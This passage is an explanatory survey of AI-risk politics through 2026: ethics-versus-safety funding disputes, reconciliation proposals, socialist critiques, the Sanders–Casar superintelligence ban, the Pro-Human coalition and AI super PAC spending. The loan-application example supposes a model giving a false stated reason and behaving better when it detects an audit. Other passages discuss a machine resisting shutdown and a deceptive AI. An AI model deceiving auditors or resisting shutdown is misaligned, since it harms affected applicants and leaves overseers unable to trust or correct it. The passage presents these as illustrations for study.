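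The ethics organisations didn't get poorer, at least at first, but they fell further behind AI safety, to which Coefficient Giving was soon committing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Whether that counts as a loss for the ethicists depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were already funding global health and animal welfare, so if AI risk took their money from anything, it was probably from those causes. But a new donor who wants to "do something about AI" might well have chosen DAIR if the x-risk community had not existed, and nobody can tell from a list of grants how many such donors there are.

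Some government measures cover both present harms and catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order addressed both, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy, elections and workers' rights. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and also requires the developers of the most powerful models to assess catastrophic risks.

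Britain fits the critics' account better. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four discussions about risk concerned subjects close to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its work, announcing that the institute would not focus on that or on freedom of speech. The new priorities included fraud and child abuse as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so fear of extinction doesn't explain the change.

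Another version of the complaint is that extinction gets more attention in public debate than most experts would give it. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their single biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that politicians and the media give existential risk too much attention.

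The survey supports the ethicists less than it first appears to. Only 4.5% of respondents named bias as their top worry. Another 4% named alignment and control, which the researchers counted separately from existential risk, even though losing control of AI is the x-risk community's main fear. People also have worries besides their biggest one. The answers date from the summer of 2024, and only about 4% of the people invited are in the final sample. Even if extinction did get too much coverage, it might have displaced stories about new gadgets rather than present harms.

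*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, reasonably concludes that the experiments count against the idea that individual readers become distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. To test this, somebody would have to count things like committee hours and research budgets, and then make a very difficult estimate of what they would have been without the warnings.

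Better data would not end the argument, because calling a subject a distraction is a judgement about how much it matters as well as how much attention it gets. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% will think half of a parliament's AI hearings is too little time for the subject, while someone who puts it at one in a billion will think a single afternoon is too much.

### Attempts to join the fields

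People have been trying to reconcile the two camps for almost as long as the camps have been arguing. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and thought their opposition to each other was misdirected. He proposed distinguishing instead between "societalists", who care how AI affects society, and "intellectualists", who build it because it is interesting. Presentists and futurists could both be societalists, and together they could persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, support safer designs, and back policies that help in both the short and the long term.

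Many of the people building AI in 2026 are doing it for money, a motive Baum's scheme leaves out. Some of them also say they care deeply about society, and a few of those belong to the x-risk community.

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that it was a mistake to treat near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to the labels themselves in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). "Long-term" can refer to more advanced systems, more distant effects, less certain claims or more extreme outcomes, and these don't always go together. For example, mass unemployment could be both extreme and soon, and a researcher who expects superintelligence in 2028 is concerned with advanced systems in the near future.

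Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed a legal idea, the *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, an ethicist and a member of MIRI could both want companies to report serious AI accidents. The ethicist might want victims to get compensation, and the MIRI member might want early warning of a system that resists control. But such an agreement lasts only while both sets of reasons support the same policy. If the law allowed companies to report in secret to a security agency, the MIRI member might be satisfied, but the victims would learn nothing.

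The two fields still split openly in 2023, perhaps partly because these proposals came largely from the existential-risk side. Baum runs an institute that studies global catastrophes, and ÓhÉigeartaigh ran the Cambridge centre that Jaan Tallinn co-founded. Ethicists who thought existential risk was a fantasy had little reason to join them in working on it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have a more modest aim, which is to look for problems that both fields already study, without first trying to merge the communities or reconcile their worldviews. They contrast this with three bad ways of handling the dispute: trying to discredit the other side, refusing to discuss the disagreement, and sharing a conference while sitting in separate rooms. The many shared problems they found include misleading benchmarks, systems that fail on unfamiliar data, and models whose decisions nobody can explain. They focus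 on shared problems partly because they think bridging the communities would first take a lot of sociological and anthropological research. The approach also makes sense because researchers can test a model together without agreeing about AI's long-term future.

### A loan application

Suppose a bank lets a language model decide who gets a loan. The model turns down a woman from a poor district, and its written reasoning is that her income is too low.

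An ethics researcher would probably start with the woman and people like her, and ask whether the bank refuses applicants from her district more often than others who are equally likely to repay. The researcher would also ask whether she can understand the bank's explanation and act on it. One common way to explain a refusal is to tell the applicant the smallest change that would have produced a different answer, such as earning £3,000 more a year. The researcher would want her to be able to appeal to a person, and would ask whether the district's residents had any say in the bank's decision to use the model.

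A safety researcher would probably start with the model and ask whether its stated reason was the real one. The researcher could resubmit the same applications with only the postcode changed. If approvals rose from 40% to 55% but the model's written reasoning still cited income, that reasoning would be false. The researcher would then look inside the network, perhaps with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler features that people may be able to recognise. One of these features might track the postcode. The researcher would also check whether the model treated poor districts better when it could detect an audit.

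Each of them needs the other's work. If the explanation is false, the woman could find a better-paid job, apply again and get the same answer, and her right to appeal would be of little use. The safety researcher might find the postcode feature without knowing that postcodes in that city are a good guide to race, which could make the bank's policy illegal. And a method that catches a model lying about a loan might later help to catch one lying about something more dangerous. Roytburg and Miller similarly suggest that a single benchmark could test both whether a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards and whether it treats different groups fairly.

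Cooperation is much harder when the two fields want opposite things. Licensing only a few companies to train the most powerful models would make AI easier to monitor, but it would also concentrate power, as Narayanan and Kapoor object. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave such conflicts aside, and admit that in some of them open confrontation may do more good than a compromise that weakens the rules. A joint audit of a bank also wouldn't help a foundation decide how to divide its next million dollars between fair lending and preventing an AI takeover.

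## What do socialists say about it?

Socialists disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Some see the warnings as advertising for the companies whose staff issue them, while others accept the danger and blame it on the race for profit. The dispute broke out in the American socialist magazine *Jacobin* in September 2026, after left-wing writers had been arguing with effective altruists for years.

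### Srinivasan and the effective altruists

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan set out the left's main complaint in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of William MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the *London Review of Books*. Halfway through the book, she was persuaded enough to set up a regular donation to a charity that gives cash to poor families in Uganda and Kenya. But she objected that MacAskill treated the symptoms of poverty without asking about causes such as debt, imperialism and the exploitation of labour. Effective altruists ask what one extra person can achieve while everyone else carries on as usual, so they take institutions as given and, in her view, the movement "leaves everything just as it is".

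Srinivasan thought the interest in AI risk showed how easily people could use effective altruism's calculations to reach a conclusion they already liked. Once a calculation includes enough future people, preventing extinction outweighs helping anyone alive today, and donors from the technology industry can conclude that the world's most important cause involves computers. She wrote that effective altruists wanted to put more money into AI research, a description that blurred the difference between building AI and making it safe. Two years later, though, Open Philanthropy promised $30 million to OpenAI, which was doing both.

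An effective altruist replied point by point in *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, arguing that the movement's leaders were unlikely to be flattering themselves, because most had started with global poverty, few had a background in technology, and they had come round to AI over several years. The effective altruist also argued that you should work to change the economic system if the value of the new system, multiplied by the probability that your efforts bring it about, is higher than the value of your next best option. Most effective altruists doubted that it was, because attempts to design new economic systems had a poor record.

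The reply conceded that the movement was probably biased towards the status quo, and that the formula works poorly when people need to act together. Suppose a reform worth £1 billion needs 10,000 campaigners. Someone who expects few others to turn up will multiply £1 billion by a tiny chance of success and give to a malaria charity instead. If all 10,000 reason this way, they lose a reform worth £100,000 per campaigner, a problem that trade unions exist largely to solve.

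One commenter unintentionally supported Srinivasan's case by warning that effective altruists might scare off "the people who have the funds and influence that we actually need" if they even evaluated radical politics.

Later critics were harsher. Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) declared that "Socialism is the most effective altruism", and the philosopher Alice Crary extended the attack to longtermism (Crary, 2023, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*). By 2026, much of the x-risk community was campaigning for treaties and laws, so critics could no longer say that it avoided politics, though they could still say that it depended on technology industry fortunes.

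### Criti-hype

Since 2023, AI ethicists have accused the x-risk community of criti-hype, Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that adds to the hype about a technology. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), the British socialist writer Richard Seymour applied the word to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

Seymour argues first that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that researchers who say a model "wants" something are describing a pattern in its output. He thinks the argument for AI risk starts with goals in this loose sense and then treats them as real causes that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

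But a machine doesn't need desires to behave as if it had them. A chess program has no feelings about its queen, but it protects the queen without being told to because it calculates that losing it makes winning less likely. According to the x-risk argument, a machine might resist being switched off for the same reason, since being off would make it less likely to achieve its goal. Seymour would have a stronger argument if he said that language models don't pursue any one goal as consistently as a chess program does.

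Seymour's second argument is about motives. On X, he had called the risk "100 percent bullshit" and a PR game. In the article, he accepts that Coxon is sincere, as is Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher who put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. But Seymour thinks their sincerity helps the company. If AGI could destroy the world, conscientious people must build it before careless people do, so "the risk is the justification" for building it.

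This is a much better argument than the claim that everyone is lying, and it describes Anthropic's own case for existing quite accurately. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) focuses more on politics, arguing that talk of an apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. The sales-pitch argument has also appeared in the business press, in Serazio's *Fortune* commentary *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026).

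### The damage already done

Branko Marcetic thinks the debate about superintelligence misses the point, though he does not dismiss the danger. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), he recounts a CNN report about an incident in which AI "almost started a war", according to one of CNN's sources. An American military analyst had used a chatbot to write about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot invented components for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials discovered the mistake.

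Marcetic also blames AI for some of the deaths in Gaza and in an American strike on an Iranian school. In the school strike, staff reportedly used Palantir's Maven system to cut target selection from hours to a few minutes, and assumed it would catch errors in the intelligence. He adds that students who let chatbots write their essays are learning less. He thinks the danger comes from people trusting a flawed technology, even if it is no smarter than they are.

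A rule that someone must check the sources of an intelligence report might have prevented this, but a ban on superintelligence would not have. Still, the ship is a poor example for separating present harms from extinction because, as Marcetic notes, a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear. Many people in the x-risk community would count an accidental nuclear war as the kind of disaster they are trying to prevent.

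The Revolutionary Communist International, a Trotskyist organisation, rejects the central argument for AI risk. In *Is AI going to kill us all?*, Wittekindt (2026) calls runaway self-improvement impossible with today's technology. He argues that models have improved mainly because companies increased model size, data and computing power by factors of ten or more, and that the models' abilities come from the human knowledge they have absorbed. On his account, a model can't overcome a shortage of chips or data by reasoning alone. He considers the models a product of humanity's collective labour, which a few monopolies took without paying and now sell back to the public.

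Shortages of chips and electricity could slow an intelligence explosion, but calling one "impossible" is too strong. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games. The danger also doesn't depend on an explosion, since people could lose control of systems that improved steadily over ten years. Wittekindt's point about ownership could be right even if he is wrong about what the models can do.

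### Socialists who accept the risk

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects examples of left-wing magazines dismissing language models as mere word-predictors. One writer in *The Nation* compared what AI knows with what a calculator knows about two plus three. The article argues that this view is hard to reconcile with the left's other complaint, that bosses are about to replace everyone with AI. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so it is not neutral in this dispute, but the quotations are real. The article also offers a fair excuse for the left's dismissiveness, which is that the same industry had recently spent a decade promoting cryptocurrency.

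The journalist Garrison Lovely had been trying to change socialists' minds since early 2024, when he wrote *Jacobin*'s cover story *Can Humanity Survive AI?* He interviewed people from both the safety and ethics camps, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who was untroubled by the idea that machines might succeed us and told him that consciousness could "go on without meat humans". Lovely concluded that the quarrel between the two camps distracted from a more important one, between people trying to make AI profitable and people trying to make it humane. A company that might gain an enormous market by building AGI has a strong reason to accept risks that fall mostly on everyone else.

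The obvious objection is that countries without capitalists also take terrible risks. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons and caused the Chernobyl disaster. Lovely accepts that a socialist society would also face pressure to build AGI, but he argues that a government has to weigh economic and military gains against stability and public support, while a company mainly has to make money. That is plausible for a government that voters can remove, but much less so for a dictatorship or a country in an arms race.

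Lovely's 2026 book, *Obsolete*, develops the economic argument. According to Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he describes AGI as "the Obsoleting Machine", which produces labour itself. He takes OpenAI at its word, since its charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Lovely, who calls himself a "reformer", argues that a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide and an AGI that threatens everyone's security have the same causes: competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. This gives campaigners a reason to work together, but it plays down a difference, since a well-regulated monopoly might treat teenagers better and still lose control of its AI.

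The day after *Jacobin* published Seymour's article, it published a reply by Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips grants that Silicon Valley has hyped useless products and that many predicted apocalypses never came. But he points out that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, there is a wolf at the end. Evidence that somebody benefits from a warning doesn't show whether the warning is true.

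Other left-wing publications were moving the same way. *The Nation* published Futrelle (2026), *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Nathan Robinson, who edits *Current Affairs*, had asked on X how AI could possibly kill everyone. His magazine's *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* says AI could cause many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why private companies should have so much power over the future. Akrawi (2026), in *The silent bomb*, also accepts that people could lose control of AI, but calls this the tip of the iceberg. He worries more about companies using AI to shape what billions of people think.

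### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department wrote safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could shut down companies that broke the law.

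Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence much more broadly than most researchers do. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That covers AGI as well as superintelligence, and a prosecutor might argue that it covers some models already on sale. Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, adds systems with dangerous abilities such as getting round shutdown commands. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, so he and Sanders presumably want a narrower definition than the one in their summary.

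Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Not all safety campaigners endorsed it; Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not passed. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders and Casar will then have to reintroduce it.

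### Do the warnings help companies sell AI?

Fear of extinction helped start two of the leading AI companies. OpenAI's founders recruited donors and staff partly by arguing that Google should not be the first to build AGI, and most of Anthropic's early money came from people who worried about existential risk. Seymour's argument fits this period well.

It fits the larger sums that came later much less well. Meta's executives spent years playing down the danger, yet Meta has been one of the biggest spenders on data centres. Anthropic's record share offering came two months after Coxon's resignation, so the alarm evidently didn't frighten investors away, but that doesn't mean it attracted them. The technology critic Cory Doctorow has a simpler explanation for the investment, which doesn't depend on talk of the end of the world. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says AI companies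 promise investors that bosses will be able to replace workers with AI, keep half of each worker's salary and pay the other half to the AI company. If a worker earned $80,000 a year, the boss and the AI company would get $40,000 each.

Warnings could also help large companies by leading to rules, such as a licensing system, that only large firms can afford to follow. But companies can't control how politicians use their warnings. Sanders's office quotes earlier promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and uses them to argue for a pause backed by prison sentences. The companies are unlikely to have planned this as marketing.

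The companies' lobbying is harder to interpret. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act on the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. Casar told reporters that some people in the industry objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. An executive who sincerely feared losing the race to China would say this, but so would one who wanted to look responsible while asking for something that might never happen. Support for a binding law that cost their own company money would be better evidence of sincerity than a speech.

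Some people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Phillips cites independent researchers, Britain's AI Security Institute and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. Bailey's warning was about the banking system, so it supports the claim that AI is dangerous but not that it could kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton is a better example, since he left Google before he began warning of extinction, and Coxon resigned before his shares vested. But the forecasters with no stake in AI who took part in the 2022 tournament thought extinction very unlikely. Counting only people with no financial interest would weaken the theory that the warnings are a sales pitch, but it would not settle how large the risk is.

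### Ownership, unions and data centres

Not all socialists who want public ownership or control of AI expect a catastrophe. In Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), Nuno Teles predicts that employers will use AI to make work less skilled and worse paid, and may create more jobs than they destroy in the short term. He rejects Luddism because AI under public control could do drudgery. Public ownership could also end the race between American companies, but it would not end the race between countries or solve the problem of aligning a superintelligence, and it would give control of the AI to whoever ran the government.

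**Unions** can act before Congress does by bargaining over how employers use AI. Phillips wants them to form a "pincer movement" with state regulation. He also warns against treating blue-collar workers as class traitors, which matters because many earn good money building data centres. But a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. If Lovely is right about the Obsoleting Machine, unions will lose this power as AI improves, so they should try to win legal protections before then. Most unions also have little influence inside AI laboratories, where a model could become dangerous before any other employer uses it.

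**Limits on data centres** are easier to enforce than limits on research, because a building that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The bill would cover sites that develop or run AI at scale, and sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and use high-performance racks or liquid cooling (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026). A moratorium could unite people who fear extinction with people who object to data centres' noise, water use and electricity bills. But companies could still train better models in the data centres they already have, or build new ones abroad.

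The ban on superintelligence is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at the systems the x-risk community fears most. It would do little for a worker whose wages are falling because of existing AI.

### A ban built on unemployment

In *Automation and its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) propose using workers' anger to win a ban. They begin with an argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that preventing small AI accidents may be a mistake, because the public won't support a ban until something goes wrong. On that view, campaigners should let accidents happen and then exploit them. Sterri and Skjelbred object that this could mean letting people get hurt for a benefit that may never come. Companies could also dismiss a small accident as a glitch, and a deceptive AI might cause no accidents until it was too late to stop it.

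Sterri and Skjelbred would rather exploit mass unemployment. If AI took many jobs at once, unions in different countries would have a common enemy, and small businesses might join them. They could force governments to ban research on more powerful AI, which would incidentally reduce the risk of extinction. The job losses would have to be sudden. If they came slowly, some people would find other work, politicians would placate the rest with small concessions, and many of the unemployed would blame themselves. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," and therefore suggest that safety campaigners might speed up automation for a while and oppose measures that soften its effects.

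They admit this could go badly wrong. Mass unemployment might bring fascists to power instead of leading to a ban, raise the risk of war, or leave skilled and desperate people willing to misuse AI. AI might also become dangerous before it had taken enough jobs to cause a revolt. The plan also needs a sudden shock, which wouldn't happen if wages fell gradually, as Teles forecasts.

Sterri and Skjelbred defend the ethics of the plan by noting that society usually allows firms to replace workers with machines, largely because almost everyone benefits in the long run. That defence doesn't work here because the campaigners would be encouraging job losses to make people angry, and their ban, if it succeeded, would prevent many of the long-run benefits that were supposed to justify the harm. A union would have good reason to regard such campaigners as enemies.

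The plan would also need two groups of campaigners, one to speed up automation and the other to organise its victims. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that it might fail if the public learned about it, which is more likely now that they have published it in a journal.

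## Who joined and who attacked it once AI became an election issue?

In 2025 and 2026 the AI x-risk community found new allies among Christian conservatives, trade unions and bereaved parents, and the Trump administration began to attack it by name. Most of these allies wanted laws to restrain AI companies, but few joined out of fear of extinction. Political funds on the two sides spent more than $70 million on the 2026 elections.

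### Conservatives and Christians

Many conservatives came to the issue through a fight over states' rights. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, describes the revolt that followed. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the clause would undo child protections her state had just passed. Seventeen Republican governors told Congress they supported American dominance in AI but would not give up the power to protect their citizens. Steve Bannon, once Trump's White House strategist, helped defeat a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

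A senator could vote against the ban without having any opinion about superintelligence, so the result shows little more than that the ban was unpopular. But the vote kept states free to regulate the most powerful models, which the x-risk community wanted.

Some religious conservatives object on theological grounds. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, calls trying to build something greater than the human mind blasphemous. Solving alignment would not satisfy Allen, because he would still see an obedient superintelligence as a false god. He has written a book against transhumanism, the movement that produced Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Other Christians are much less hostile to AI. In May 2025, a group of ministers wrote to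 the White House that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate, as long as it did so responsibly.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was largely responsible for bringing these groups together. In March 2026 it announced a statement of shared principles, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Hardin (2026) describes in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. The declaration's signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Parents RISE! and Progressive Democrats of America, as well as PauseAI and the campaign group ControlAI.

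Several hundred people attended FLI's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. According to *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026), the speakers included Bannon, Bernie Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. The same day, more than 50 organisations launched a separate group, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose co-founders include FLI's Anthony Aguirre and the businessman Frank McCourt.

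The speakers had different worries. Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' federation, praised an agreement that stops Microsoft from training AI on pupils' data. Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after talking to a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children. She said parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's safety online. Sanders talked about tens of millions of lost jobs and wanted to ban superintelligence.

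Sanders and Bannon also disagreed about what to do. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted an executive order and said America must cut China off from its chips. A president could offer to lift a chip ban in return for a treaty, but a permanent ban would give China little reason to sign one.

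Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Bannon, Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck were all "fighting for the same thing" (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*). The campaigners do share the general aims of keeping people in charge and making companies answer for the harm they do, but they differ on extinction, which is the main worry of PauseAI and Coxon but not of Weingarten or Garcia.

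### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing public distrust of AI. His source, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, called the network of organisations top-down rather than grassroots, according to Roytburg.

The attack widened in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" (Combs, 2026, *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?*), and senior officials attacked effective altruism (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called the ideology "dangerous", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the military into submission.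 The administration also used internet memes to portray effective altruists as the enemy (Gold, 2026, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*).

According to Forlini, the administration opposed a slowdown mainly because it feared that China would overtake the United States and that share prices, which depend heavily on AI companies, would fall. The argument about China is serious, because if only American companies stop, a Chinese company may build the most powerful systems first, and the US government would have no control over them. Sanders's answer is a treaty, which may or may not be achievable.

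But the argument about China would be just as strong if effective altruism (EA) had never existed. Forlini suggests that attacking the movement was a way to discredit worries about AI before they turned into laws. EA was a convenient target because most of its members lean left and some have argued for open borders. But it doesn't represent everyone who wants to restrain AI, since neither Bannon nor the archbishop belongs to it.

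The movement has no official spokesperson, and its best-known figures replied separately. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP, in an article eNCA ran, that some of the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" to be misunderstood, and that he saw the attention as a chance to explain them. Critics in the White House had circulated a memo accusing the movement of putting "shrimp over families", mocking its concern for animals. The philosopher Peter Singer replied on his newsletter, in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), that donors using GiveWell's advice had given $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 per life. His reply is a good answer to the complaint about shrimp, but it doesn't address the charge that effective altruists exaggerate the danger of AI.

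EA also drew criticism from the left. In an October *New Republic* article, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) accused the movement of giving Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding wealth.

The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini reports that hostility to AI appeared to grow after the campaign began, and most Americans in the *Politico* poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But existential risk came last when the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, asked people in 2025 what worried them about AI. These results are compatible, because a person can think there is a real chance of catastrophe and still worry more about losing a job next year.

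### The contest over Alex Bores

The money came mainly through *super PACs*, funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wanted a single federal AI law that would override state laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave another $25 million.

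Public First started a few months later to oppose it and to support stricter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, and Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. The gift may still help fund campaigns indirectly, because paying for the non-profit's other work can free up other donors' money.

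The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. White's *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* reports that shortly before the June 2026 primary, Leading the Future had spent $6.3 million against him and Public First about $3.5 million for him. By the end, the two networks had spent $21.3 million on Bores, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. He lost to Micah Lasher.

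Leading the Future had shown that a candidate who wrote an AI law could face millions of dollars in hostile advertising, but it is hard to tell whether the advertising decided the race. According to White's figures, other groups had already spent $7.6 million supporting Lasher, more than all outside groups had spent supporting Bores. Bores also faced well-known rivals, including Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy.

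Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). As a losing candidate, he had an obvious reason to look for something positive, but the AI super PACs' later behaviour gives his claim some support. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI was.

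White thinks the quarrel between the funds is mostly commercial, with OpenAI and Anthropic each wanting rules that suit their own business. Anthropic could gain if strict rules burden its competitors more. But the sides did not divide neatly by company. Gage lists Dream NYC, a group whose donors included both OpenAI and Anthropic staff, among Public First's allies.

### The midterms

By 6 November 2026 AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, according to Gage. The industry's side accounted for $27.9 million and its opponents for $44.4 million. (An Axios count had put the safety side at $48 million by mid-October, so the two counts evidently include different groups.) The industry's opponents included two groups that were separate from Public First and concentrated on defeating candidates:

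| Network | Where the money came from | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Lost all three competitive races that Gage counts |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and its researchers | Most of its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten of the candidates they opposed lost |

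Leading the Future's biggest bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In one Florida district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First, the other main fund.

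These results reflect the parties' fortunes more than the funds' influence. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House and won the Senate. Of the nine candidates Gage names as supported by Public First, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. The exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency funds had also spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent. Nearly all the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans too, so the perfect record is weaker evidence of the funds' influence than it seems.

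It is also unclear how much AI affected people's votes. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but a lifelong Democrat could call AI a major factor and still have voted the same way without it. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly attributes the Democrats' victory to worry about AI and technology. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided only some local races and ballot measures.

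The ballot measures are the best evidence because people voted on them separately from the parties. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. The main complaints about data centres concern electricity bills, water and noise, so these votes show that people will restrict the industry, but not that they fear superintelligence.

After the election, Trump's former press secretary, Sean Spicer, urged Republicans to pass their own AI law before 2028 in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026). Hashim expected Congress to pass tough rules for the most powerful models in early 2027, though Trump would still have to sign them. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) warned that the new Democratic majority was likely to divide over what to do. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million and promised to return in 2028.

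### Paid video makers

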